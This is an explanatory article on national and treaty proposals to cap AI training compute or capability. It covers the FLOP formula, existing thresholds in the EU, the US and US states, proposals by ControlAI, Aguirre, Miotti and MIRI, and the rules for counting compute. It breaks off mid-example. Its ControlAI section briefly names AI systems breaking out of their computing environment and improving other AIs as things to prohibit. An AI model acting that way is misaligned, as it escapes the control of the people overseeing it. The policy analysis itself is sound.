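# Legal ceilings on AI training compute and AI capability in national law

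## What is a legal ceiling on AI training, and how does it differ from the thresholds already in law?

A legal ceiling on AI training is a rule in national law that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence system with more than a set amount of computation, or to build one above a set level of ability. A modern AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It acquires its abilities during training, when specialised chips run huge quantities of text and other data through the function and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. The computation used to train the leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal.

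The European Union, California and New York have each set a statutory threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, and a US presidential order also contained one for about fifteen months. These thresholds determine which developers must test their models, report on them or publish documents about them, whereas a ceiling would forbid the training itself.

### How to count training compute

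Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has covered, because it is an amount and not a speed.

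Engineers estimate it with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

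Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It is history now as far as the frontier is concerned. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

An inspector could also estimate the total number of operations from the number of chips, their working speed and the length of the run, without learning anything about the model's design or its data. Meta reported using up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors, each of which sustained roughly 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 69 days.

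A limit on C restricts the product of N and D, so a developer can still train a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more. Under a limit of 10^25, a model of Llama's size could train on about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what Meta used. A model with 70 billion parameters could train on 24 trillion.

The formula 6 × N × D covers one training run, but statutes tend to count more, so for legal purposes its result is closer to a minimum than to the final figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage on general data, and omit the test runs before it and the refinement after it. The EU counts compute cumulatively, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic data. California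 and New York also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

### Four kinds of rule

A *trigger threshold* is a number of training operations above which duties apply but training remains lawful. The EU sets one at 10^25 operations. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The presumption classifies it as a model "with systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

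A *compute ceiling* forbids training that uses more than a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is a draft treaty rather than a national law, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training in FLOP. The parties would verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking their use.

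A *capability ceiling* bans AI systems based on what they can do, regardless of how much computation went into them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, contains one. According to the sponsors' description in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would prohibit developing or deploying an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

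A *conditional pause* bans training above a line until a stated event occurs. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the same bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* adds that the department would have to be fully staffed. A conditional pause still needs a line, in operations or in abilities, because developers must know which projects to stop. The one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not define "advanced" by a number of operations. The pause also has no expiry date, so if Congress created the department but underfunded it, developers would face something very like a permanent ceiling.

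Any of these prohibitions could be set by statute, agency rule or treaty. A ceiling in a statute binds developers directly, and only the legislature can change it. An agency can change a ceiling in its own rules without a new vote by the legislature, as long as it stays within the powers the legislature gave it. A treaty binds the states that join it, and its ceiling will generally apply to companies only after each state passes its own law.

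### One number, two legal effects

The figure 10^25 has legal force only when a clause attaches a consequence to it. In the EU, a model whose training compute exceeds that figure is presumed to present systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest this presumption but must show, from the model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk.

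If another legislature enacted a law that said "no person shall train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations", it would use the same number and unit as the EU's threshold, and could use the same method of counting. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that amount. A developer with such a model must run tests and file reports under the EU rule, and may argue that the model is harmless. The prohibition would make it unlawful to complete the training run, so the developer would have no finished model whose abilities it could cite in its defence.

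If a trigger is set too low, the developer of a harmless model has to do unnecessary tests and paperwork, whereas a ceiling set too low keeps the model from being built. An argument that justifies 10^25 as a trigger therefore does little to justify it as a ceiling. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the European threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. That is a sensible way to choose which models to watch. A prohibition at the same level would need evidence that training beyond it is dangerous enough to forbid, and a model can be among the most advanced of its year without being that dangerous.

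### The thresholds already on the books

Four measures have used training compute as a trigger. One of them is no longer law, and New York's has yet to take effect.

| Measure | Line | What applies above the line | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
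| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, and incident reports within 72 hours; a published safety framework and a filed disclosure statement from large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

None of the four thresholds forbids training a model, whatever its size. Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the European threshold but none of the American ones, since its total training compute is a little over a third of 10^26 operations.

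The European duties in the table follow the list in *General-Purpose AI Model Governance*, an unsigned explainer. They apply in addition to the documentation and copyright duties that every provider of a general-purpose model has. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the American order the "first living example of a compute threshold". President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on taking office.

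California and New York define the models their laws cover in almost the same words. Counsel Stack's copy of the Californian definitions sets the line at "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened either to veto the New York bill or to replace its whole text with California's, and a compromise then replaced much of the original with similar language. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. The codified text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page gives the 2027 starting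 date.

Both states also classify a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. In New York, any developer above the 10^26-operation threshold must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model with fewer legal obligations than an established company.

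Two provisions of New York's act come nearer to a prohibition than the table suggests. Section 1428 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact persons. A company that files it and pays may train at any scale, although the section's wording, "no large frontier developer may develop", reads like a ban.

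The other provision requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company's framework included a promise to stop training at some level of danger, the state could in effect enforce a ceiling that the company had written for itself. The act does not require such a promise, and a company that had made one could withdraw it if it published the changed framework and a justification within thirty days.

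### Why lawmakers reach for computation

Legislators worry about what a model can do, and computation is only a proxy for that. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. A test of abilities needs a model to test, and by then much or all of the training has happened. But developers have to reserve chips and electricity well ahead of a large run, and can calculate the total computation from the planned size of the model and its data. The AI Act's recitals rely on this predictability and, as Pinsent Masons explains, expect providers to know that they will pass the threshold before they have finished the model. This matters even more for a prohibition than for a reporting duty, because people need to know in advance whether a planned action would be a crime or an offence.

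A count of operations is also easier to check than a judgement such as "dangerous", because officials can compare a developer's declared total with its chips and the time they ran. Frontier training costs millions of dollars and usually depends on specialised hardware, so a high limit does not affect universities, small firms or individual researchers. That dependence also gives officials physical equipment to monitor, which is why the draft treaty relies on tracking chips.

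Compute limits are useful only if training compute is related to a model's ability. The evidence for this link comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities improve much less regularly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article responds that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

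These jumps give reasons both for and against a ceiling. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and safety tests can miss them, there is a case for stopping a training run before it begins. But the same unpredictability means nobody can show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right place to stop. Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model after its release, and better methods steadily reduce how much training a given ability requires. The article therefore recommends treating a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it. A trigger can be imprecise because a closer look at the model follows. A pure compute ceiling has no such second step, so its number must be considerably more accurate than the thresholds now in law need to be.

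## Who has proposed a ceiling, and at what level?

Published proposals for a compute ceiling range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The cluster that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would reach the lower limit in less than two days and the upper limit in about five years. Several well-known proposals set no ceiling in operations. Some leave the number to a regulator, while others ban superintelligence directly and use compute only to decide who needs a licence.

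### ControlAI's licences and prohibitions

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, in October 2024. Phase 0, "Safety", calls for countries to immediately adopt laws and institutions intended to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo the national measures. Phase 2 is a research programme for powerful AI that people can control.

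Phase 0 is based on four rules. No AI may improve other AIs, a rule meant to prevent recursive self-improvement. No AI may be able to break out of the computing environment its operators chose. Developers may not build "unbounded" systems, whose behaviour they cannot predict and limit. No AI may reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

An independent national regulator would enforce these rules and license models above a certain size. It could shut down a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, have a team dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

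*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI's brief for lawmakers, proposes requiring a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer would have to submit a plan for reducing risks that includes shutdown procedures. A cloud provider or data centre would need a compute licence if its equipment can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and it would have to track its hardware and check its customers' identities. A company that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

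A hundred H100 processors at full power perform roughly 10^17 operations a second. A data centre of that size would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the compute licence would cover data centres far too small for frontier training. Covering them makes sense if the regulator fears that a developer will split one large run across many small sites. ControlAI gives no reason in the brief for either number, although 10^25 is also the European Union's threshold.

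Training above the 10^25 line would require the regulator's permission, so the line would work as a ceiling only if the regulator refused every application. The outright prohibitions in ControlAI's brief concern capabilities, and they also apply to models below the licensing thresholds. They are nearly the same four as in *A Narrow Path*. A developer that broke them could lose its licences and face criminal prosecution, and the regulator could delete its AI systems. A board of the regulator would define the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

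The brief's rule that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems" is very broad. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that helps an engineer fix the training software for a new model. A regulator would have to decide how much help counts as improvement.

In a later article, *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI opposes a domestic ban on new data centres and calls instead for a global prohibition. It argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta want superintelligence and that data centres are only a means to it, so a policy that does not target superintelligence directly will fail. The prohibition would come through "conditional agreements, such that no country leaves itself stranded", which presumably means that each country's commitment would depend on the others'.

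The emphasis has changed more than the aim, because the 2024 plan and the brief already included the ban on superintelligence. The idea of a national regulator with a numerical limit in its rules has become less prominent. The argument against data centre bans also partly applies to compute ceilings, since a count of operations is an indirect target too. But a limit on training at least applies to the activity that produces the models, and nothing in the article rules out the 10^25 licence.

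### Aguirre's limit of 10^27

Anthony Aguirre proposes the highest ceiling, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual work. Aguirre wants every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to impose two hard limits:

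- a limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation that goes into any output of a model, most of which is normally training compute;
- a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs.

He includes the second limit because the most capable systems need a lot of computation to run as well as to train. By his rough conversion, 1,000 H100 processors running a model perform about 10^18 operations a second, so 10^20 operations a second corresponds to about 100,000 of them. A cluster that fast would reach the training limit in about 116 days.

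Aguirre explains in a footnote that he chose 10^27 because it was more computation than any AI system had used in training at the time. He adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified once researchers better understand how capability grows with computation. The limit is therefore based on past training runs rather than on an estimate of where danger begins, and it would leave every model of early 2025 lawful.

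The margin was also thin. If training compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year from Llama 3.1 405B onwards, a leading training run would have reached 10^27 in the second half of 2026. This extrapolation suggests that a limit well above the largest training runs in 2025 could start to restrict them within about two years.

Aguirre intends the ceiling as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence, which helps explain why it is so high. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. To address that danger, he proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so that they pay for harm even if nobody proves that they were at fault. Executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A licensing system would sit above these liability rules.

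*Keep the Future Human* sets out its licensing tiers in the Appendixes. Before training a system that is strong in all three properties, a developer would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan. Nobody could train or deploy a model above either compute limit until an international agreement lifted the cap. This top tier has no exceptions for particular developers or purposes.

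Aguirre's ceiling would begin in one country. In his example, the US executive branch cites national security and orders companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The order covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The last group may be smaller than it sounds, because TSMC of Taiwan makes the vast majority of the relevant chips. The United States encourages other countries to do the same and warns them that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.

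Within about a year, companies operating in the country would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor", a party that could stop the chips by withholding a cryptographic signal they need to keep working. After these steps, the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip manufacturing would negotiate a treaty and set up an agency. The agency and the member states would agree on limits that are legally binding in each member state. The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

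Aguirre also compares his scheme with *A Narrow Path*, which he says would channel all frontier development through a single international entity. That entity would be the one exception to ControlAI's prohibitions. Aguirre endorses that plan too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own.

### Treaty drafts with a limit of 10^24

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a full draft treaty with two compute thresholds. Above the Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP, each state would have to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems. Between the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers and users would have to show that they follow safety regulations, such as outside audits, information security and forecasts of dangerous capabilities.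 The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use, so it combines a compute ceiling with a capability ceiling.

This is the strictest of the proposals because it covers "possession and use". Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times the compute that the Moratorium Threshold allows, and Article II makes no exception for existing models. Anyone can download that model, so a state that joined the treaty today would have to make companies and private users delete their copies.

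Miotti does not explain the choice of 10^24. The treaty calls both thresholds imperfect and has member states meet at least once a year to review them, on the assumption that dangerous systems will need less computation over time. An international agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

Member states would have to report where large concentrations of advanced chips are, protect whistleblowers, and regularly test a plan for stopping a training run before or immediately after it crosses the threshold.

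A related policy paper had suggested a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be exempt from the threshold, but the draft treaty leaves it out. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, a forum post of the draft, approved of the omission, arguing that the case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that this is as true of an international body as of a company or an army. The objection is strong, but it makes the moratorium hard to end. The draft treaty tasks its agency with researching "highly powerful" AI and gathering evidence that such systems are safe, but does not specify whether the agency may train above the threshold to do so.

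Two years later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, used the same figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither. The cluster Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would exceed 10^22 FLOP in about 26 minutes.

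Unlike Miotti, the MIRI researchers would let people keep using existing AI. Their prohibition covers new training, so Llama 3.1 405B could stay in use, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The prohibition would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which the researchers think could take decades.

They give three reasons for such a low threshold. First, nobody knows at what scale of training AI becomes particularly dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do enormous harm, so they prefer to err on the low side. Second, some capable models of 2025 were only slightly above the threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Third, algorithms and data keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable when the agreement starts than it is today, perhaps much more.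 The coalition could change both thresholds during the negotiations or afterwards.

To carry out MIRI's draft agreement, each signatory would need laws of its own on several matters besides the ceiling:

- an approval procedure for training runs between the two thresholds;
- a duty to report AI chips, with the power to inspect sites and to monitor what the chips do;
- a prohibition on research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify;
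- export controls on AI chips and on the inputs for making them.

The research ban matters more here than in Aguirre's scheme. It is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms, which would otherwise let developers build more capable models under the same ceiling. It also intrudes more on ordinary scientific work than any limit on computation does. Officials would have to enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers, because research on algorithms can leave much less physical evidence than a cluster of thousands of chips.

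The MIRI researchers chose a treaty because they expect a national ceiling alone to achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The agreement also gives countries a reason to join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, would allow only member states to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

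The researchers acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, risking leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Proposals that leave the number open

*Defense in Depth* (2024) is an action plan that Harris, Harris and Beall wrote for review by the US Department of State, but that does not make it department policy. The three work at the company Gladstone AI and spoke to more than two hundred people in government, industry and research over thirteen months.

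The plan's executive summary recommends that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and issue licences. It also recommends criminal and civil liability, and emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. It does not call for Congress itself to outlaw large training runs or any particular amount of computation. Under such a licensing law, training without a required licence would be illegal, and the agency could refuse to grant one.

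Harris and colleagues expect the regulator to set and update its own thresholds. They propose deriving these from an "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the best existing one. Their example aims for a timeline of 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under worst-case assumptions.

A simplified calculation with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, illustrates the method. Spreading that training over 18 months would require about 8 × 10^17 operations a second, or some 2,000 H100 processors at the rate Meta achieved. A regulator that wanted at least 18 months' warning could therefore require a licence for larger clusters. If better algorithms halved the computation that such a model needs, the permitted size would have to halve too. The method is more principled than picking a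 round number because it bases the threshold on a government's need for time to respond, but it does not show which models are dangerous.

The plan's figures still caused confusion. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, praised the structure of the recommendations but found the compute thresholds too aggressive. One of the report's authors replied that every figure was a worked example, not a recommendation, since any concrete threshold could soon be out of date. One example set a threshold just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Mowshowitz answered that readers will treat such numbers as proposals, so authors should choose examples they would be willing to enact. That seems to me good drafting advice, because people tend to repeat a number from an influential report without its caveats.

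*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would temporarily halt training above a critical amount of computation. It, too, sets no figure of its own for that amount. The system would combine laws with chips that have built-in limits on operations, registers of chip owners and quotas on chip production, so that a forbidden training run would be technically difficult as well as illegal.

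The paper says that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP and clusters of 10^20 operations a second. It calls 10^25 an "initial ceiling", but the same sentence says that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny, which makes it a trigger threshold. The paper favors limits on computation over tests of dangerous abilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly.

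### Why the figures differ a thousandfold

| Proposal | What it forbids | Conditions below the ban | Legal form | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | Systems above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence at any scale | Safety regulation from 10^21 | Treaty, with national laws to carry it out | Until an agency has compelling evidence of safety |
| Harris and colleagues | No fixed amount | Licences, at thresholds the regulator sets | US statute, then international law | No end date |
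| ControlAI | Superintelligence and three other kinds of system | Training licence from 10^25 | National law; a global ban in its later article | 20 years is the aim of *A Narrow Path* |
| Keep the Future Human | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running a model above 10^20 FLOP per second | Registration from 10^25 | US order, then treaty | Until an international agreement lifts it |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a line still to be chosen | Controls on chips and their buyers | Global regime | Temporary |
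| MIRI's draft agreement | New training above 10^24 FLOP; some research | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Treaty, with national laws to carry it out | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades |

Much of the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 comes from a disagreement about how close current systems are to danger. Aguirre puts his ceiling above every model of early 2025, which makes sense only if those models are tolerable under ordinary regulation and liability. The MIRI researchers think nobody can tell how much further training is safe, and they would cap training well below the scale developers have already reached.

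Their views also depend on whether a government could tighten the limit later. Aguirre can start with a high limit because he expects an agency to lower it when algorithms improve. A commenter on *On the Gladstone Report* doubted that regulators would ever reduce a threshold once it was enacted. If so, the initial limit must be low enough to allow for years of progress, and the commenter concluded that it might have to exclude GPT-4, a model already in wide use. The commenter added that people who do not know this reasoning would find such a limit ridiculously low.

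Much of the remaining difference between the proposed ceilings comes from how they treat existing models. A legislature that wants to leave current products unaffected, along with successors of the same size, has to set the ceiling above the largest of them, as Aguirre does. The MIRI researchers avoid that constraint by keeping old models lawful and applying the ceiling only to new training, so it can be as low as they think safety requires. People can keep using today's models, but companies that finished large models before the law took effect gain a lasting advantage, because no newcomer could lawfully train one of the same size. Miotti's ban on possession removes that advantage, but it also takes away tools that people already rely on.

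## How would the number be set, and what would count towards it?

A legislature can base a compute ceiling on a danger or on an existing model. In the first case, officials estimate how much training compute produces the ability they fear and set the limit some way below that. In the second, they pick the largest model they are willing to accept and set the limit just above the compute used to train it. The thresholds now in law offer little guidance on either method. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, point out that European and American regulators chose different numbers without explaining why.

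### Working forward from a dangerous ability

The forward method is a division:

ceiling = compute at which the dangerous ability appears ÷ safety margin

If researchers expect an ability to appear at about 10^27 operations but think it could appear with a tenth as much, the ceiling is 10^26. They would get the first figure by testing a series of smaller models, plotting the ability against training compute and extending the curve.

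Extending the curve works well for a model's prediction error but much less well for its abilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that compute only weakly predicts average scores across many tasks and does not reliably predict the score on any single task. A forward calculation depends on predicting performance on single tasks, because designing a pathogen and breaking into a computer network are specific skills.

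Refinement after pre-training makes the prediction even harder, because it can improve a model with little extra compute. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. Erben and colleagues cite work from 2023 that raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using extra training that took about 2% of the original compute. If a dangerous skill improved in the same way, a model could pass a safety test at 9.8 × 10^24 operations and acquire the skill before it reached 10^25.

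The safety margin therefore has to cover gains that nobody has measured yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* follows this reasoning in setting its limit at 10^24, but it does not estimate the dangerous level of compute that would be divided by the margin. Someone equally worried about superintelligence could defend 10^23 or 10^25 on the same grounds.

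One margin may not suit every danger either. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the threshold is ten times lower, at 10^24, for systems trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Biden's executive order also set a lower threshold for such systems, but there it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations compared with 10^26 for other systems.

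### Working backward from an acceptable model

The backward method starts with firmer evidence, because the chosen model exists and people can test it. But it assumes that other models trained with the same amount of compute will be about as safe. That assumption is weak, because better data or refinement can make one model considerably more capable than another trained with equal compute.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that nearly all major frontier AI rules assume larger pre-training runs are the main source of new abilities. He wrote in January 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and had begun to improve models' reasoning by other means. If that shift continued, he warned, such rules would become less effective just as risks from the new methods grew. A ceiling set just above last year's model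 would have this problem, since developers could keep the pre-training run the same size and improve the model in other ways.

The choice of reference models also affects the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an example of working backward from existing models, though for a much lower threshold. The Commission wanted a figure that would indicate whether a model is "general-purpose" at all, so it looked for the compute typically used to train models with about a billion parameters. The eight models it listed used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, nearly a ninefold range, and the model with the most parameters used the least compute. An earlier list included several models below 10^23 from academic groups and research non-profits. The Commission dropped them as unrepresentative and changed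 its proposed threshold, settling on 10^23.

A backward calculation can also go wrong because published estimates usually leave out training stages that statutes count. If a legislature set its ceiling just above a model's published figure, that model could exceed the limit once officials included those stages.

### Where the candidate lines fall

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations and that the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26. The table compares these and Llama 3.1 405B with the four round numbers that appear most often in proposals and laws.

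| Ceiling | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Largest runs of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 20 times the limit | 38 times the limit | 500 times the limit |
| 10^25 | 2 times the limit | 3.8 times the limit | 50 times the limit |
| 10^26 | 20% of the limit | 38% of the limit | 5 times the limit |
| 10^27 | 2% of the limit | 4% of the limit | 50% of the limit |

At the historical growth rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, which is roughly how long they take to get from one line in the table to the next. Another year of that growth would have taken them past every line in 2026, but this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any actual model. Few developers report their training compute, as Erben and colleagues note, so figures for closed models usually come from outsiders.

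The number of models above 10^25 is also uncertain. Erben and colleagues forecast it for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. They recommended raising the European trigger to 10^26 so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That is a sensible reason to raise a trigger, because officials have to assess each model above it. It is a weaker reason to raise a ceiling, because a high count there mainly means that newcomers could no longer match many existing models.

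### Two sets of counting rules

A statute also has to specify which operations count towards a model's total. Aguirre wrote one set of rules for his proposed ceiling, in an appendix to Keep the Future Human, and the European Commission wrote another for the EU's trigger threshold, in its guidelines. The Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

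Aguirre counts a computation if a different result from it could have changed the model's output, and calls the network of these computations the "compute causal graph". If another AI model wrote some of the training data, the graph also includes that model's training, and so on backwards. The chain stops where a person has significantly changed the input.

The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly updates its parameters. It then lists exceptions. Where the text has no explicit rule, the table below gives what the general principle implies.

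| Activity | Keep the Future Human | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, including the training of any model that scores the attempts | Counts, except the training of the scoring model |
| Synthetic data | Running and training the model that wrote the data both count | Running that model counts unless the data is public; training it does not |
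| Distillation | The teacher's training counts | The teacher's training does not count |
| Discarded trial runs | Do not count if people chose which to discard | Do not count if only people learned from them |
| Fine-tuning someone else's model | The original model's compute counts | The original model's compute counts, but small changes bring no new duties |
| Merged models | All the models' compute counts | All the models' compute counts |
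| Numerical precision | No rule | All operations count equally |
| Runs split across sites or companies | All parts count | All parts count; usually one party is responsible |

A statute should not count parameter updates alone. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them, and producing them can take far more computation than the updates. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. A law that counted only the updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

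The two sets of rules treat discarded runs similarly. Under a ceiling of 10^25 operations, a company could spend 10^26 on experiments, provided that no model it kept exceeded the ceiling and the experiments contributed only what its staff learned from them. Both exclusions depend on people carrying those lessons from the experiments to the next model. If software chose the best of a hundred trial runs and built the next model from the results, the other ninety-nine would also count towards the total under Aguirre's principle. Both exclusions would therefore cover less as AI systems did more research without people.

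The European Commission also leaves out safety tests and other purely diagnostic work. A ceiling should do the same, or developers could gain room for training by testing less.

### One distilled model, two verdicts

The largest disagreement concerns distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Suppose a country has a ceiling of 10^25 operations. A developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. The teacher has a trillion parameters and took 10^26 operations to train, so if it was trained lawfully, it must be older than the law or come from abroad.

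Under Aguirre's rule, the student's total includes the teacher's training:

9 × 10^24 + 10^26 = 1.09 × 10^26 operations

The student is nearly eleven times over the limit, and training it is unlawful. (Aguirre's own ceiling of 10^27 would permit both models.)

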